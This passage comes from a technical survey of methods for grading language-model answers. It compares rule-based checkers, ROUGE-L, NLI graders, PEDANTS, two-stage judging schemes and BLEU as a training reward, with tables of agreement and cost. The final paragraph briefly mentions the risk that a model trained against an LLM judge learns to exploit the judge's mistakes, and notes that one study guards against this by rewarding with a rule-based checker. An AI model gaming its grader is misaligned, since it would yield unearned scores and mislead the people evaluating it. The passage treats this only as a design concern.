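| Qwen3 8B, reading | −29.7 | 0.0 | −29.7 | down 7.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | down 13.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |

The rules underestimated the accuracy of every model in the table, but by different amounts, so some models rose in the ranking even though their measured accuracy fell. Rankings sometimes shifted more on single question sets. On SQuAD-v2, Phi-4 14B fell 18 places and Falcon 3 7B rose 14.

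On reading comprehension, most models followed the "Final answer:" format almost perfectly, and the errors came from ROUGE-L. For Gemma 3 4B, a typical case, ROUGE-L disagreed with the labels on 33.6% of answers and understated the model's accuracy by 30.8 points, so it must have wrongly rejected about 32% of all answers and wrongly accepted only 1.4%. The researchers attribute the errors to wordy final answers, which can score below the study's default threshold of 0.5 because of their length alone. A lower threshold would probably have accepted many of them.

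The MATH result may also understate what rules can do. Gemma 3 27B lost 2 points there to extraction failures and 27 to matching failures. In one published matching failure, the model put its final answer, 45, in a LaTeX box, and the comparison with the reference "45" failed. Other checkers look inside such boxes, so better settings would probably close some of the 20-point gap between Math-Verify and the encoder.

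### Entailment models and PEDANTS

An NLI model can grade answers without any training on question answering. Balamurali and Cheng joined the question to both answers and used the probability that the candidate entails the reference. This is a one-way test, so extra detail in the candidate is not penalized. They also added an overlap signal, which is 1 if the reference appears word for word in the candidate and 0 otherwise. They combined the two with a logistic regression fitted on 5,000 HotpotQA questions.

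These are the results on their 3,000 long-winded answers. The Matthews correlation measures agreement between two sets of yes/no labels and is 0 for a grader that does no better than chance:

| Grader | Accuracy | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 28.6% | 0.06 |
| BEM | 82.3% | 0.55 |
| NLI model | 83.6% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 0.64 |
| NLI model with overlap signal | 84.5% | 0.66 |

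The combined grader was right on 27 more answers than GPT-4o, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The 89.9% accuracy in the paper's abstract does not match the results table. The paper's cost comparison is rough because it uses parameter counts and assumes GPT-4o has about 200 billion. The NLI model has fewer than half a billion, so the saving is large even if GPT-4o is much smaller than assumed.

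*PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) presents a classifier that makes more use of word overlap. The paper adapts seven rules from the judging of trivia competitions. For example, one rule accepts common variants of a name, and another requires exact dates. The classifier predicts the type of question and which rule applies, then combines these predictions with token F1, precision, recall and the words themselves.

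Two of their examples show why this helps. "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" and "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021" both have a token F1 of 0.5. The first is a correct answer to a question about who was president, while the second is too vague for a question about when he took office. A single token F1 threshold would accept both or reject both, but one that depends on the type of question can accept the first and reject the second.

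Li and colleagues measured the cost of grading 10,000 answers:

| Method | Time | Size | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 3 seconds | none | free |
| PEDANTS | 1 minute | 5 MB | free |
| RoBERTa classifier, on a GPU | 5 minutes | 499 MB | free |
| Prometheus 2, an open LLM judge, on a GPU | 18.7 hours | 12 GB | free |
| GPT-4 | 2.3 hours | unknown | $120 |

At 200 milliseconds per answer, the encoder from *BERT-as-a-Judge* would need about 33 minutes to judge 10,000 answers on a laptop. GPT-4's price is out of date, but the order of the methods is still informative.

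GPT-4 agreed best with people across the study's eight datasets. PEDANTS did better than the RoBERTa classifier on short answers and worse on long ones. Exact match, token F1 and BERTScore agreed with people about 25% to 90% of the time, depending on the dataset. PEDANTS recognizes few synonyms. If "chilly" did not occur in its training data, PEDANTS can only use word overlap to compare it with "cold".

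A trained classifier can also do much worse than a formula on an unfamiliar kind of question. *CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of PEDANTS, reports results on 1,688 answers about cause and effect, where the choice is often between two options such as "more" and "less". Token F1 disagreed with people on 51 answers at a threshold of 0.5, 100 at 0.7 and 303 at 0.3. BEM, which was trained on SQuAD answers, disagreed on 702, partly because it accepted pairs such as "Wednesday" and "Thursday". Token F1 did well because the answers were short and wrong ones shared few words with the reference.

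### Why a fallback can leave most errors in place

*BERT-as-a-Judge* also tests a two-stage scheme that uses the rules first and the encoder only if extraction fails:

| Agreement with the labels | Rules | Rules, then encoder | Encoder alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Reading comprehension | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

The scheme hardly helps on reading comprehension because it seldom calls the encoder. Averaged over the 36 models, extraction failed on only about 6% of the answers, mostly from very small models, while the rules misjudged 27%. The rules had already correctly marked some of that 6% as wrong, so correcting the rest added just 2.2 points. Nearly all the errors occurred when extraction succeeded but ROUGE-L rejected a right answer, and the scheme does not send those answers to the encoder.

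A better scheme would send the rejected answers to the second stage. *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 6,720 answers by Qwen3-8B to physics and astronomy olympiad problems. Its rules accepted 739 answers. A DeepSeek model then judged the other 5,981 and accepted 1,753, which raised the share of answers marked right from 11% to 37%. The scheme still needed the judge for 89% of the answers, so it saved little. Chen and colleagues also assumed, without checking, that the judge would have accepted all 739 answers the rules accepted.

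Outside mathematics too, a rule-based checker's rejection can be weak evidence that an answer is wrong. *General-Reasoner* (2025) covers questions from many subjects, including physics, engineering and economics. It reports that, in a sample of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, a checker built on Math-Verify accepted 22.2% and a small trained model accepted 78.7%. Lists and verbal answers caused the most wrong rejections.

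### Accepting, rejecting and judging

An overlap score allows a scheme with two cut-offs. Pairs above the upper one count as equivalent, pairs below the lower one count as non-equivalent, and a judge decides those in between. Suppose a benchmark with short answers has 1,000 pairs, half of them equivalent, and the scores fall into three bands. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Token F1 | Equivalent pairs | Non-equivalent pairs |
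|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 250 | 10 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.8 | 200 | 140 |
| 0.1 or less | 50 | 350 |

Suppose also that the judge is wrong on 5% of the pairs of either kind in every band. The expected results are:

| Scheme | Judge calls | Errors | Share marked equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge decides everything | 1,000 | 50 | 50.0% |
| Accept high scores, judge the rest | 740 | 47 | 52.2% |
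| Accept high, reject low, judge the middle | 340 | 77 | 45.7% |

Using both cut-offs saves 66% of the calls and adds 27 errors. The added errors come from the 50 paraphrases that the lower cut-off rejects, and they make the model being tested look worse than it is. Using only the upper cut-off, which accepts high scores, saves just 26% of the calls but adds no errors.

More generally, let $n$ be the number of pairs in a band, $q$ the share of them that the overlap rule gets wrong, and $e$ the share that the judge would get wrong. Deciding the band without the judge saves $n$ calls and adds

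$$n(q-e)$$

errors. In the high band, $q$ is 10/260, or 3.8%, which is below the judge's 5%. In the low band it is 50/400, or 12.5%. A real judge probably makes fewer mistakes on near-identical pairs than on difficult ones, so a researcher should measure $e$ separately for each band.

The same cut-offs can fail badly in another domain. If the models answered in full sentences, 300 of the 500 equivalent pairs might score 0.1 or less. With the same 350 non-equivalent pairs in that band, rejecting every pair in it would be wrong 46% of the time. In code, accepting pairs in the high band is the greater risk, because a program that differs from the reference in one operator can score above 0.8.

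### Choosing the cut-offs

A researcher can choose the cut-offs from a random sample of pairs from the domain, labelled by people:

1. Sort the sample by overlap score.
2. Starting at the top, lower the upper cut-off as long as the share of non-equivalent pairs above it stays within the error rate that the study can tolerate.
3. Starting at the bottom, raise the lower cut-off in the same way, counting equivalent pairs as errors.
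4. Test both cut-offs on a second labelled sample, since they will look better than they are on the sample used to choose them.

If too many pairs with the highest or lowest scores are misclassified, the scheme should drop that cut-off and let the judge decide those pairs too. The check should also cover each answering model separately, because a rule that rejects one model's phrasing more often than another's can change their ranking.

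*Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) studies schemes in which a cheap language model handles some records and an expensive one handles the rest. It found that an earlier method for setting the cut-off often missed its accuracy target, because people usually set cut-offs on small samples. If a random sample of $n$ pairs from a band contains no errors, the band's true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 2% therefore takes about 150 labelled pairs from that band with no errors.

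The SQuAD results of Bulian and colleagues suggest that the upper cut-off may accept little besides exact matches. The number of judge calls saved then depends on how often a model's answers match the reference exactly. A scheme could skip nearly all the judge calls for Luke's answers to SQuAD, but almost none for Mixtral 8x7B's answers to DROP.

The large measured savings come from schemes whose first stage is a small trained model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes one that sends only responses with middling scores to an LLM judge, and cites a 70% to 80% reduction in cost with less than 2% loss of accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested similar schemes for scoring answers against a rubric, and set the cut-offs on data separate from the test data. On seven datasets, the scheme matched the best LLM judge for 5.6% to 46.8% of its cost.

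However, two-stage schemes are rarely more accurate than the best single judge. In another test that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites, the gain was at most 2.7 points even with the best possible cut-offs, because the LLM judge tended to be wrong on the same cases as the small model. Overlap metrics make different mistakes from LLM judges, but the judge can correct only the cases it receives, and rejecting the lowest-scoring pairs in the first stage removes many paraphrases before the judge sees them.

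### BLEU as a training reward

Overlap scores can be more useful for training a model than for grading its answers. Developers often train models with a reward model, a language model trained to predict which answers people prefer. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether BLEU could replace the reward model.

For each of 889 prompts, users had chosen between two models' answers. Each answer was given a BLEU score for its similarity to references written by other language models. With five references per prompt, the answer with the higher score was the users' choice 74.2% of the time. A reward model with 27 billion parameters agreed with the users 77.6% of the time (75.6% according to the paper's introduction), and always choosing the longer answer agreed 65.1% of the time. With a single reference, BLEU's agreement was over 72% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reference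 but only 60.9% when the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B did.

For training, the model wrote several answers to each prompt and learned to produce more like those that scored above the group's average. These are the average scores on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge:

| Model | Before training | Random reward | Imitating the references | BLEU reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 35.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
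| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 25.8 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1 | – | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU came close to the reward model on both Qwen models and slightly beat it on Llama, and it scored answers up to 48 times as fast. The random reward did much worse, so the training procedure alone does not explain the improvement. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. They rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases.

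These results are consistent with BLEU's poor record on equivalence. A BLEU reward only has to rank several answers by the same model to the same prompt, so it needs no threshold, and random errors partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. BLEU's agreement with users still tended to be lower when the difference in length between the references and the answers was larger, with a correlation of −0.78 across the models that wrote the references.

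BLEU also agreed poorly with reward models on mathematics, which Chang and colleagues attribute to equivalent expressions that look different. For their physics problems, Chen and colleagues use only the rule-based checker as a reward, so that the model cannot learn to exploit an LLM judge's mistakes. They keep the LLM judge for the final evaluation.
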